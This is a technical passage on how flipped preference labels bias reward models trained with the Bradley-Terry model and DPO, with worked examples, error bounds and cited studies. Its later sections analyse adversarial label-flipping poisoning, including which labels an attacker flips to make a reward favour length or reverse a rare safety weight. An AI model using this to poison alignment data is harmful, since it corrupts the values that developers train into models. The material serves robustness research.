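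The argument also covers elliptical features, because logistic regression gives equivalent answers when the axes are stretched or rotated. It relies on the symmetry of the features and doesn't require the labels to enter through c. Accordingly, *Robust 1-Bit Compressed Sensing via Hinge Loss Minimization* (Genzel and Stollenwerk, 2018) gives a similar guarantee for the hinge loss, which doesn't split into a label-free part and a term in c. With Gaussian features, the paper's estimate recovers the direction despite random flips, and its error falls as one over the square root of the number of measurements.

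Flips shrink the logistic estimate more than the covariance-based one. With Gaussian features and reward gaps whose standard deviation is 2, flipping 20% of labels reduces the logistic estimate to 42% of its original length and the covariance-based estimate to 60%. The logistic estimate shrinks more because tanh(θ·x/2) flattens as the weights grow, so the weights have to shrink by more than 40% to reduce the implied c by 40%.

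The two-feature example isn't rotationally symmetric, because quality and length differences are always +1 or −1. The logistic estimate still keeps its direction, shrinking from (2.20, 0) to (1.05, 0), because every pair has a reward gap of the same size and all the gaps shrink equally.

This result depends on annotators ignoring length. Suppose instead that they mildly prefer longer answers, so that the true weights are 2.20 for quality and 1.00 for length. The reward gap is then 3.20 when the better answer is longer and 1.20 when it is shorter. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces these gaps to 1.25 and 0.67, which gives weights of 0.96 for quality and 0.29 for length. The length weight therefore falls from 45% of the quality weight to 30%.

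### A two-kind dataset that turns the logistic estimate

The change in direction is easiest to see when each pair tests one feature. Suppose half the pairs differ by one unit of friendliness, with x = (1, 0), and half by one unit of accuracy, with x = (0, 1). (Swapping the answers reverses both x and the label, so it doesn't affect c.) The true weights are (1, 4.60), so 73% of annotators prefer the friendlier answer and 99% prefer the more accurate one.

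No pair involves both features, so logistic regression fits each weight separately, and flips shrink each weight the same way they shrink the best-fitting reward gap for a single pair. Flipping 20% of the labels cuts the weight on friendliness to 0.57 and the weight on accuracy to 1.35. This reduces the ratio of accuracy's weight to friendliness's from 4.6 to 2.4.

| Flip rate | Logistic weights | Ratio | Covariance-based weights | Ratio |
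|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1.00, 4.60) | 4.6 | (0.46, 0.98) | 2.1 |
| 1% | (0.98, 3.90) | 4.0 | (0.45, 0.96) | 2.1 |
| 10% | (0.78, 2.11) | 2.7 | (0.37, 0.78) | 2.1 |
| 20% | (0.57, 1.35) | 2.4 | (0.28, 0.59) | 2.1 |
| 40% | (0.19, 0.40) | 2.1 | (0.09, 0.20) | 2.1 |

The covariance-based ratio is 2.1 at every flip rate, which is wrong even with no flips. The logistic ratio is correct with no flips and approaches 2.1 as the flip rate rises. Most of this change happens at low flip rates, which remove much of the large accuracy weight but little of the small friendliness weight.

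As the flip rate approaches one half, the logistic weights approach zero, and so do the predicted reward gaps θ·x. For small gaps, tanh(θ·x/2) is nearly θ·x/2, so the logistic condition becomes approximately Σθ/2 = c, and its solution is twice the least-squares estimate Σ⁻¹c. Heavy uniform flipping therefore gives logistic regression nearly the same errors of direction as least squares, whatever the features.

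In this dataset, the turned weights still rank every training pair correctly because both weights are positive. But they can misrank pairs in which one answer is better on one feature and worse on the other. For example, if one answer is three units friendlier than another but one unit less accurate, its true reward is 1.60 lower, and 17% of annotators would prefer it. After 20% of the labels are flipped, its fitted reward is 0.36 higher, which implies that 59% would prefer it. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the original two kinds would not reveal this mistake.

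### Uniform flips can make the ranking no better than chance

When there are more kinds of pair than weights, uniform flips can also make the linear estimate rank the training pairs wrongly. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a theorem that Long and Servedio proved in 2010 for a class of losses that includes the logistic loss. For any uniform flip rate above zero, there is a dataset whose unflipped labels a linear rule can fit perfectly, but on which the linear rule fitted to the flipped labels does no better than guessing.

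A small dataset modelled on their construction shows the mechanism. The features are accuracy and length, and the true weights are (200, 0), so annotators care only about accuracy. There are three kinds of pair:

| Share of pairs | Feature difference (accuracy, length) | True reward gap | Fitted gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 0) | 200 | 1.64 |
| 25% | (0.05, 0.25) | 10 | 0.73 |
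| 50% | (0.05, −0.05) | 10 | −0.05 |

Annotators almost never choose the less accurate answer, even when the true gap is 10. With enough data and no flips, logistic regression finds the true weights. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gives weights of (1.64, 2.60). The learned reward then depends more on length than on accuracy, and it is higher for the wrong answer in half of the pairs.

The flips in this example don't depend on length. In every kind of pair, the more accurate answer wins 80% of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. The pairs with a large accuracy difference keep the accuracy weight near that value. In the other pairs, accuracy then contributes a gap of only 0.08, far below 1.39. Raising the length weight makes up much of this shortfall in the second row and worsens the fit by a smaller amount in the third.

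The covariance-based estimate is no better here. Without flips, it gives weights of (1.13, 2.10) and ranks the same half of the pairs wrongly. With 20% flips, it gives 60% of those weights and makes the same mistakes. A method can therefore be robust by van Rooyen and colleagues' definition and still be badly wrong, because the definition only compares its accuracy with and without flips and sets no minimum for that accuracy.

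A reward flexible enough to assign each kind of pair its own gap would avoid the wrong rankings in this dataset. It would give all three kinds a gap of 1.39, with the right sign. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that such a model needs more data.

They also show that strong regularisation makes a linear fit robust to uniform flips. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, such as λ/2 times the squared length of θ. When λ is large, the weights stay close to zero and the logistic estimate is approximately c/(2λ). This estimate points along c, and uniform flips don't change the average direction of c.

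In the three-kind dataset, c points along (1.15, 0.15), which ranks all the pairs correctly, with or without flips. But a strongly regularised fit does not correct for overlapping features. In the original two-feature example, suppose the better answer is also the longer one in three quarters of the pairs. Annotators still ignore length, but winners are longer on average, so c is (0.80, 0.40). A heavily regularised fit would then give length half as much weight as quality, even with no flipped labels.

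## What happens when flips depend on the content of the answers?

Uniform flips shrink every entry of the label-feature covariance c by the same factor. Flips that depend on the answers shrink some entries more than others, and they can give a nonzero entry to a feature that no annotator cared about. The estimate then turns towards that feature, and collecting more data does not correct this.

As before, let the flip rate ε(x) depend on the pair but not on which answer the annotator picked. Flips then shift the expected label by −2ε(x)m(x). Multiplying this shift by x and averaging over the dataset gives the change in c, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the bias of the covariance-based estimate:

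b = −2Σ⁻¹E[ε(x)m(x)x].

With a uniform flip rate, this bias is pure shrinkage. If ε(x) varies, b can point in a different direction from the estimate.

### Which features gain weight

The vector m(x)x is the features of the answer that most annotators prefer minus the features of the other answer, scaled by how strongly they prefer it. When features are uncorrelated, the bias in a feature's weight is −2 times the average of the product of ε(x), m(x) and the difference in that feature between the two answers, divided by the variance of that difference. The weight therefore rises if flips occur mainly on pairs in which the preferred answer has less of the feature, and falls if they occur mainly on pairs in which it has more, even if the feature's true weight is zero.

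In the two-feature example, annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time and ignore length. Suppose 40% of labels flip when the better answer is shorter, and none flip when it is longer. The mean flip rate is 20%.

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Flip rate | Expected label for the better answer, before → after | Records favouring the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 50% | 0% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 90% |
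| Better answer is shorter | 50% | 40% | 0.80 → 0.16 | 58% |

The quality weight is the average of the two final labels, (0.80 + 0.16)/2 = 0.48. The length weight is half their difference, (0.80 − 0.16)/2 = 0.32. Flips therefore move the covariance-based estimate from (0.80, 0) to (0.48, 0.32), rotating it by 34 degrees. Uniform flips at 20% would also lower the quality weight to 0.48 but would leave the length weight at 0.

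The logistic estimate turns by a similar amount. It has two weights to fit two win rates, so it can match both exactly. The weights must add up to 2.20, the log-odds of 90%, and differ by 0.32, the log-odds of 58%. This gives (1.26, 0.94), an angle of 37 degrees.

The learned reward fits the recorded labels exactly, so checking it against more of them would not reveal the error. Annotators who liked length and never had a label flipped would produce the same records. The learned reward also ranks every pair in this dataset correctly. But if one answer is one unit worse than another and two units longer, its learned reward is 0.61 higher, which implies that 65% of annotators would choose it, when only 10% would.

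### How large the bias can be

The vector b adds an error b·x to the gap that the estimate assigns to each pair. A natural measure of its size is the root-mean-square of this error over the dataset,

‖b‖_Σ = √E[(b·x)²] = √(bᵀΣb).

Multiplying the formula for b by bᵀΣ gives

‖b‖_Σ² = −2E[ε(x)m(x)(b·x)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2√E[ε(x)²m(x)²] times ‖b‖_Σ. Dividing both sides by ‖b‖_Σ leaves

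‖b‖_Σ ≤ 2√E[ε(x)²m(x)²] ≤ 2√E[ε(x)].

The second step holds because m(x)² is at most 1 and ε(x)² is at most ε(x). Neither bound depends on the Bradley-Terry model or any particular distribution of features.

In the example, Σ is the identity matrix, so ‖b‖_Σ is the ordinary length of (−0.32, 0.32), which is 0.45. The first bound, 2√(½ × 0.4² × 0.8²), is also 0.45. The two are exactly equal because ε(x)m(x) is 0.16(q − l), a linear function of the features, and a linear estimate fits a linear shift exactly. If the shift had a part that no linear function could fit, the bias would be smaller than the bound.

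The second bound requires only the mean flip rate, but it is much looser. In the example it is 0.89, which is more than the length of the unflipped estimate, 0.80.

The square root in the bound matters most at low flip rates. Uniform flips at 1% can produce a bias ‖b‖_Σ of at most 0.02, whereas content-dependent flips with a mean of 1% can produce one of 0.2. Suppose that only 1% of pairs differ in whether an answer contains a dangerous instruction, that annotators always choose the safe answer, and that every one of those labels flips. If the pairs' other features are unrelated to safety, the covariance-based weight on safety goes from +1 to −1. The bias is then exactly 0.2, because the norm averages the error over all pairs and 99% of them don't involve the feature. ‖b‖_Σ can therefore be small even when the weight on a rare feature is completely reversed.

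### Flips on close calls and on clear pairs

Both the formula for b and the first bound multiply the flip rate by m(x), so the same flip rate contributes more to each when annotators agree more. A pair with a 99% preference contributes about five times as much to b as a pair with a 60% preference and the same feature difference and flip rate.

Flips on clear pairs also greatly distort the logistic estimate, because each pulls on the weights with nearly full force. Luo and colleagues simulated flips only on pairs whose true rewards differed by at least 3.5, where annotators agree at least 97% of the time. Flipping 5% or 10% of all labels in this way roughly doubled the average angle between the logistic estimate and the true weights, from 0.078 to 0.150 radians.

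Flips on close pairs mainly affect the scale of the reward. Luo and colleagues explain that clear pairs determine the direction of the weight vector, while the error rate on close pairs indicates how long it should be. A flip on a close pair looks like ordinary disagreement, so many such flips make annotators seem less certain than they are.

The discount for close calls disappears if flips depend on which answer the annotator picked. Suppose 40% of votes for the shorter answer turn into votes for the longer one, and votes for the longer answer never flip. The overall flip rate in the two-feature example is again 20%, but the covariance-based estimate is now (0.48, 0.40). The length weight would still be 0.40 if every pair were tied in quality, because the longer answer wins 70% of ties under these flips.

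For one-sided flips like these, the bound loses the factor m(x) and becomes 2√E[ε(x)²], where ε(x) is the overall chance that a label for that pair flips. In this example the bound is 0.51, and the bias again equals it. The looser bound, 2√E[ε(x)], still holds.

### When errors fall on differences that are hard to see

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be hard not only when two answers are close in quality, but also when the difference is large but hidden. For example, a fluent answer may contain a serious error that takes ten minutes to find. Raters with little time then fall back on features they can check quickly, such as length, fluency and format. Their votes split almost evenly, which implies a small reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

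Xing proves that uneven attention can reverse the fitted ranking of two answers even when the majority is right in every comparison. Xing's model scales the log-odds instead of flipping labels, but flips can also reverse the ranking. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 86% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley-Terry model. C's flaw is hard to see next to A, so 45% of the labels on that comparison flip, while none flip on the other two.

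A still beats C in 54% of the records. But A now wins only 57% of the time on average across its two opponents, while B wins 60%. When all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders answers by their total wins, so it ranks B above A. A more flexible reward model would not help, because this one already gives each answer its own score.

Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The log-odds of one model beating the next, summed around loops of three or more models, differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model could reproduce them. Uneven flipping would produce this inconsistency, but so would uniform flipping or voters with different tastes, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

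### What simulations show about direction

Luo and colleagues compared uniform and content-dependent flips in simulated data with known true weights. They combined 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, 10 or 50 features and three strengths of preference into 12 settings, and used 100 datasets for each setting and flip rate. They measured the relative error, which is the distance between the estimated and true weights divided by the length of the true weights. They also measured the angle between the estimated and true weights, which depends only on their directions.

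For content-dependent flips, they chose a nuisance direction at right angles to the true weights and made pairs with a high value along it more likely to flip. A pair one standard deviation above the mean was about seven times as likely to flip as a pair at the mean. The features came from an exponential distribution, shifted to average zero, which has a long tail on one side. (Swapping answers at random would make the feature differences symmetric, but it leaves yx unchanged, so the fit would be the same.)

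Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, plain logistic regression had a relative error of 0.632 under uniform flips and 0.666 under content-dependent flips. The angles were 0.383 radians (22 degrees) and 0.591 radians (34 degrees), respectively. With correct labels, the relative errors were about 0.16 and the angles about 0.15 radians.

| Flip rate | Relative error, uniform flips | Relative error, content-dependent flips | Angle, content-dependent flips |
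|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.407 | 16° |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.602 | 24° |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.759 | 37° |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.897 | 58° |

The relative errors for the two kinds of flip are close because shrinkage accounts for most of each. An estimate with the right direction but only 40% of the right length has a relative error of 0.60. The angle is more informative here because a developer can rescale a weight vector to correct its length but not its direction.

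Uniform flips should not change the direction of the logistic estimate in this simulation, because the features were Gaussian. The angle still more than doubled, from 0.150 to 0.383, almost entirely because of sampling noise. Flips shrink the signal in c but not its random scatter, so the typical angle grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε). For the four flip rates, this factor is 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5. The average is 2.6, which would increase the angle from 0.150 to 0.39. With far more data, the part of the angle due to sampling noise would shrink towards zero.

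The same calculation predicts an angle of about 0.40 for the content-dependent simulation, well below the observed 0.591. The remainder is a bias that more data would not remove. Not all of this bias comes from the dependence on content, because uniform flips can also change the direction of a logistic estimate when the features are skewed. Luo and colleagues ran uniform flips only with Gaussian features, so separating the two effects would require a run with uniform flips and skewed features.

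When Luo and colleagues used Gaussian features with the same nuisance-direction flips, the direction was again safe. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, a pair's value z along the nuisance direction is independent of its reward gap. The entry of c for that direction is then

E[(1 − 2ε(z)) m z] = E[(1 − 2ε(z)) z] × E[m].

Positive and negative reward gaps are equally likely, so the expected label m averages zero and the entry is zero. With unlimited data, these flips have the same effect as uniform flips at the same mean rate. With skewed features, m no longer averages zero, and z and the reward gap are generally dependent even when they are uncorrelated.

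Gaussian features give no such protection when the flip rate depends jointly on the nuisance feature and the reward gap. The flips in the two-feature example are of this kind, since they occur when the better answer is the shorter one. Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which labels are flipped on every pair that a chosen wrong direction ranks differently from the true weights. If annotators almost always choose the answer with the higher reward, the recorded labels agree almost perfectly with the wrong direction. For rotationally symmetric features, including uncorrelated Gaussians with equal variances, two directions 36 degrees apart disagree on 20% of pairs. Flipping a fifth of the labels is therefore enough to make a reward that is wrong by 36 degrees fit the recorded labels almost perfectly.

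### Length, fatigue and agreement with the user

Answer length is the best-documented candidate for a real cause of content-dependent flips. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, but the extra length often did not improve safety-critical quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the role of length more directly, using legal answers whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. They regenerated the lower-quality answer in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, then had returning annotators judge the new pairs. By their estimate, length was associated with about 66% of the better answers' original advantage above chance. This estimate depends on an assumption about how length and quality combine, and a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions.

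*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looked for individual labels that had pushed a reward model towards length. An influence function estimates how much each training example changed a model's behaviour. The researchers used one to select the 100 most suspicious labels in HH-RLHF, and four people, two of them authors, relabelled the pairs without seeing the original labels. In these pairs, the chosen answer often contained factual errors and the rejected one was more accurate. This resembles the two-feature example, but because the researchers picked extreme cases, it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

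These studies can't distinguish flipped labels from real preferences. If annotators would still favour the longer answer when paying full attention, length belongs in the true weights and the estimate is correct.

Xu and colleagues argue that longer answers take more effort to judge, so fatigue may cause more errors on them. If flips depend only on the pair's average length and absolute length difference, and the better answer is the longer one as often as the shorter one, the flips weaken the reward model's weights on whichever features distinguish the answers in long pairs, without adding weight to length.

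In the earlier dataset, half the pairs differ only in friendliness and half only in accuracy, with true weights of 1 for friendliness and 4.60 for accuracy. If the accuracy pairs contain long answers and 40% of their labels flip, while the friendliness pairs have no flips, the logistic weight on friendliness stays at 1.00. The weight on accuracy falls to 0.40, from more than four times the friendliness weight to less than half of it.

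Agreement with the user can bias the estimate, as length can. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. If annotators sometimes chose such an answer over a more accurate one that they would have preferred on reflection, the estimate gives agreement a positive weight it should not have.

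### A calculation for strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another cause, raters' state while they work. They suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters under such strain, and the strain raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, then the recorded probability of choosing it rises from p₀ to p₀ + fδ.

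With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the validating answer's win rate rises by three percentage points. If the two answers would otherwise tie, the validating one wins 53% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), about 0.12. That is close to the smallest increase in the gap that a three-point rise can produce. If 90% of raters already preferred the validating answer, the same three points would add 0.39 to the gap.

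In the tied case, 6% of votes for the other answer flip to the validating one, so only 3% of all labels are wrong. Only one-sided flips can move a tie. The resulting gap is small, but it recurs in every similar pair, and a policy trained with a weak penalty for drifting from its reference model can magnify it.

The three-point rise and the gap of 0.12 follow from the assumptions by arithmetic. The calculation shows how much a shift of a given size would matter, but not whether the shift exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure f or δ, and they call their values illustrative. The evidence they cite for strain among annotators comes mostly from content moderation, and they found little direct evidence about people who rank answers. No one has shown that strained raters prefer validating answers when ranking.

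The shift would be difficult for an auditor to detect if raters who share an employer and a workload also share their errors. Correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift, but it reduces the independent evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, one judgement each, and an assumed correlation of 0.1 within each group. The effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. At that size, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about seven percentage points, more than twice the shift the auditor would be looking for.

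## How far can an adversary with a limited number of flips move the estimate?

An adversary with corruption budget α can flip αn labels in a dataset of n pairs, and we want to bound the largest shift in the estimate that these flips can cause. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this shift, because the number of labels the adversary can flip grows in proportion to the dataset.

### Two bounds on the covariance-based estimate

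If the adversary flips a set F of labels, the label-feature covariance c changes by

c̃ − c = −(2/n) × (sum of yᵢxᵢ over F).

Suppose no feature difference x is longer than L. F contains at most αn pairs, so c moves by at most 2αL. The estimate is Σ⁻¹c, and Σ⁻¹ stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/λ_min(Σ), where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of x along the direction in which it varies least. This gives the length bound:

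length of the shift ≤ 2αL / λ_min(Σ).

The length bound is weak when the compared answers hardly vary along some direction. A different bound needs no condition on the features. Let b be the shift, and measure it by ‖b‖_Σ, the root-mean-square change in the fitted reward gap over the dataset. Then

‖b‖_Σ² = b·(c̃ − c) = −(2/n) × (sum of yᵢ b·xᵢ over F).

The Cauchy-Schwarz step used for content-dependent flips applies here too. A variable that is 1 on flipped pairs and 0 elsewhere has a root-mean-square of at most √α, and b·x has a root-mean-square of ‖b‖_Σ. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2√α‖b‖_Σ, which gives the weighted bound:

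‖b‖_Σ ≤ 2√α.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves both limits on how far corrupted labels can move the label term. Its labels are 0 and 1, so a flip changes a label by 1 and the factor of 2 disappears.

When flips target a rare feature, the bias can reach both bounds. In the earlier safety example, flips on the 1% of pairs that differ in safety moved the safety weight from +1 to −1. The resulting ‖b‖_Σ of 0.2 equals the weighted bound for a 1% budget. If safety is the only feature, L is 1 and λ_min(Σ) is 0.01, so the length bound is 2, which equals the change in the weight.

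With many features, the weighted bound is usually more informative than the length bound. The length bound implies that ‖b‖_Σ is at most 2αL/√λ_min(Σ). With d features, L² is at least dλ_min(Σ), so this limit is at least 2α√d. It can only improve on the weighted bound of 2√α if d is smaller than 1/α. When α is 1%, that requires fewer than 100 features, and a language model's internal state has thousands.

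### The two-feature example with a 20% budget

Suppose an adversary in the two-feature example wants the reward model to favour long answers and may flip 20% of the labels. The most damaging labels to flip are votes for an answer that is better but shorter, because each flip lowers the quality weight and raises the length weight. With 90% of votes going to the better answer, votes for better but shorter answers make up 45% of the dataset, so the adversary can use every flip on them.

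Each of these winners has a quality difference of +1 and a length difference of −1. Flipping 20% of all labels therefore changes c by 2 × 0.20 × (−1, +1) = (−0.40, +0.40). The features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the covariance-based estimate moves by the same amount, from (0.80, 0) to (0.40, 0.40).

The logistic estimate again matches the recorded win rates exactly. When the better answer is longer, it still wins in 90% of the records, so the weights add up to 2.20. When it is shorter, it now wins in only half, so the two weights are equal. The estimate moves from (2.20, 0) to (1.10, 1.10).

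Both estimates turn by 45 degrees, the most that a 20% budget allows. Content-dependent flips with the same mean rate turned them by only 34 and 37 degrees, because some of those flips changed votes for the worse answer into votes for the better one, partly offsetting the rest. A slightly larger budget would make both estimates rank the worse answer higher in every pair where it is longer, which is half the dataset.

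The covariance-based estimate has moved by 0.57. Every x has length √2 and λ_min(Σ) is 1, so the length bound is 2 × 0.20 × √2, also 0.57. The weighted bound is 0.89.

### Features without rare extreme values

The weighted bound has a square root because the flipped pairs may account for all the variation in b·x, as in the safety example. If the features have light tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, no small set of pairs can account for all of that variation.

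The sum over F is largest when F contains the pairs with the largest values of |b·x|. For light-tailed features, the most extreme fraction α of these values are around √log(1/α) standard deviations from zero, up to a constant factor. Multiplying by the fraction flipped gives a limit on ‖b‖_Σ of order α√log(1/α), in place of √α. For a Gaussian distribution and a large dataset, we can calculate the limit exactly:

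| Budget α | Limit on ‖b‖_Σ, any features | Limit, Gaussian features | Limit, uniform flips at rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.063 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.200 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.447 | 0.234 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.894 | 0.702 | 0.400 |

The last column shows the average effect of random flips. At a budget of 1%, an adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do up to about three times as much harm as random flips when the features are Gaussian, and up to about ten times as much when they are arbitrary.

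Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) describe a similar contrast between corruption-resistant methods in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. Earlier methods that assumed only limited moments of the features guaranteed an error of order √α. Their method, which discards poorly fitting examples, achieves an error of nearly order α when the features are light-tailed.

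The light-tailed limit also holds only for large datasets. With d features and n pairs, sampling adds a term of order √(αd/n), which falls below α only when n exceeds d/α. For 4,096 features and a 1% flip budget (α = 0.01), that threshold is about 410,000 pairs, more than twice the size of HH-RLHF.

### The logistic estimate can move much further

The logistic estimate has no finite bound unless its weights are limited. In the two-feature example, 5% of all labels are votes for a worse, shorter answer over a better, longer one. If the adversary flips all of them, the better, longer answer wins every time, and the fit has no finite solution. Both weights grow without limit while their difference stays at 2.20, so the direction approaches 45 degrees. Flipping 5% of the labels is then enough for the turn that required flipping 20% above. The same flips move the covariance-based estimate only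 to (0.90, 0.10), a turn of 6 degrees.

Each of these flips changes the recorded winner to the answer that most annotators prefer. The flips distort the logistic estimate because it uses how often annotators dissent to set the size of the reward.

To obtain a bound, suppose the developer allows only weights that keep every reward gap between −G and G. Let γ be the smallest slope of σ over that range. The slope is smallest at the ends, so

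γ = σ(G)(1 − σ(G)) = 1 / (2 + e^G + e^(−G)).

Logistic regression without a limit looks for the weights whose implied c matches the recorded one. If the weights move by b, the implied c moves by at least 2γ‖b‖_Σ² when multiplied by b, because tanh(gap/2) rises at least 2γ times as fast as the gap. Flips can change the same product by at most 2√α‖b‖_Σ. Therefore

‖b‖_Σ ≤ √α / γ.

The argument still works when the best weights lie on the edge of the allowed range, because convexity keeps the limit on the weights from increasing the shift beyond this bound. A similar argument turns the length bound into αL/(γλ_min(Σ)).

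The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.105 at a gap of 2. For large gaps it falls by a factor of about e, or 2.7, with each further unit. With a budget of 1%, the bound grows as follows:

| Largest allowed reward gap G | γ | Bound on the shift, √α/γ | Largest shift the range permits, 2G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 5.7 | 8 |
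| 5 | 0.007 | 15.0 | 10 |

The bound is useless at a largest gap of 5, because two fits within that range can't differ by more than 10 anyway. The same is true for any largest gap above about 4.5, where annotators agree 99% of the time. This argument therefore gives no guarantee for a reward model that represents such strong preferences, even if the adversary controls only one label in a hundred.

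The actual shift can be much smaller than the bound, because γ is computed as if every pair had the smallest allowed slope. In the two-feature example with a 20% budget and G = 2.20, γ is 0.09 and the bound is 5.0, or 3.1 in the version based on length. The actual shift, from (2.20, 0) to (1.10, 1.10), has a length of 1.6.

Zhou and colleagues bound the distance from the true weights θ* rather than from the unflipped estimate. If θ* lies in the allowed range, their bound has the same corruption term √α/γ plus a sampling term of order √(d/n)/γ, up to constants and a small regularisation term. More data shrinks the sampling term towards zero but does not reduce the corruption term. If the features also have length at most 1 and λ_min(Σ) is at least ξ, the corruption term is α/(γξ) when the distance is measured in ordinary length.

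The factor 1/γ appears in nearly all published bounds for learning from preferences. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the curve in the Bradley-Terry model, which makes strong preferences hard to measure. They report that an earlier analysis by Mandal and colleagues lacks the factor only because of an error in its proof.

### No method can remove all of the error

These bounds apply to estimators with no defence against flipped labels. A better method could reduce the error, but an adversary can always make some pairs of true rewards indistinguishable.

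Suppose two weight vectors, θ₁ and θ₂, give the first answer of a pair win probabilities p₁ and p₂. To generate labels, we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair and record a win for the first answer if the number is below its win probability. If we use the same random numbers for both weight vectors, a pair's two labels differ only when its number falls between p₁ and p₂, which happens with probability |p₁ − p₂|.

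If |p₁ − p₂| averages slightly less than α and the dataset is large, an adversary has enough flips to change every label that differs. After these flips, data from θ₁ look exactly like unflipped data from θ₂. Any method must give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them its error is at least half the distance between θ₁ and θ₂.

In the two-feature example with a 1% budget, the adversary can make a true win rate of 90% look like 91%. These rates correspond to quality weights of 2.20 and 2.31. The data can look the same whether the true rate is 90% with flips or 91% without them, so any weight a method returns is off by at least 0.058 in one of the two cases. With a million unflipped pairs, the standard error of the weight would be about 0.003.

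More generally, σ has a slope of at most ¼, so two rewards whose gaps differ by 4α on average give win probabilities that differ by at most α on average. The worst-case average error in the reward gap is therefore at least about 2α. Awasthi and colleagues also give a lower limit of order α for the wider family of models that includes logistic regression.

Rare features make the limit worse. If a feature appears in only a fraction α of pairs, the adversary controls every label that carries information about it. No method can then distinguish a true weight of +1 from −1, so in one of the two cases its error is at least √α in the weighted measure. Without an assumption about the features, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √α in that measure.

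Related limits come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in the worst case the loss from corrupted data grows with the number of features. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a lower limit proportional to the amount of corruption per sample. Zhou and colleagues argue that the 2021 limit, of order dα, also applies to learning from preferences, because learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from the rewards themselves.

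The known upper and lower bounds on the policy's loss in reward still don't match. When the data cover only some feature directions well, the best upper bound is of order √α, while the lower bound is of order α.

### How many flips does a chosen target take?

An adversary may want a particular reward model rather than the largest possible error. The fitted reward depends on the labels only through c, so the adversary needs flips that move c to a value that produces the target model. Each flip moves c by at most 2L/n, so the number of flips must be at least n/(2L) times the distance c has to move.

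Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of flips an adversary needs to make DPO learn chosen target weights (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*). They assume that log-probabilities are linear in the features up to a normalising term, that each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, and that the loss includes a penalty on distance from the reference weights. The adversary then needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the gradient of the total unflipped loss at the target weights and β is DPO's penalty strength. Because g sums over all pairs, this minimum normally grows in proportion to the size of the dataset for a fixed target.

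Reducing β doesn't necessarily increase the number of flips needed to reach a given target. Yang and colleagues conclude that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so more flips may be needed to cancel a given gradient, but the part of the gradient that comes from the data also contains a factor of β.

The bound is exact for the adversary's target in the two-feature example, where moving c by (−0.40, +0.40) requires flipping at least 20% of the labels. It is too low for c = (0.48, 0), the value that uniform flips at 20% produce. The bound for that target is 11%, but an adversary needs to flip 16% because each flip lowers the quality entry of c by at most 2/n. Uniform flipping needs 20% because a tenth of the flips fall on votes for the worse answer and cancel the effect of another tenth.

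Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give a bound that accounts for this. Let Δ list the changes in label probability that some attack makes, one entry per pair. Only the part of Δ that is a linear function of the feature differences affects the fitted reward. If PΔ is that part, the cheapest way of producing the same reward changes the label probabilities by a total of at least

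(sum of the squared entries of PΔ) / (largest absolute entry of PΔ).

For uniform flips at 20% in the two-feature example, each entry of PΔ is 0.16 or −0.16, so the lower bound is 16% of the number of pairs, which equals the true minimum number of flips. Kusaka and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this minimum. In their simulations, the lower bound was within a factor of three to four of the sum of the absolute entries of PΔ, a simple estimate of the number of flips needed.

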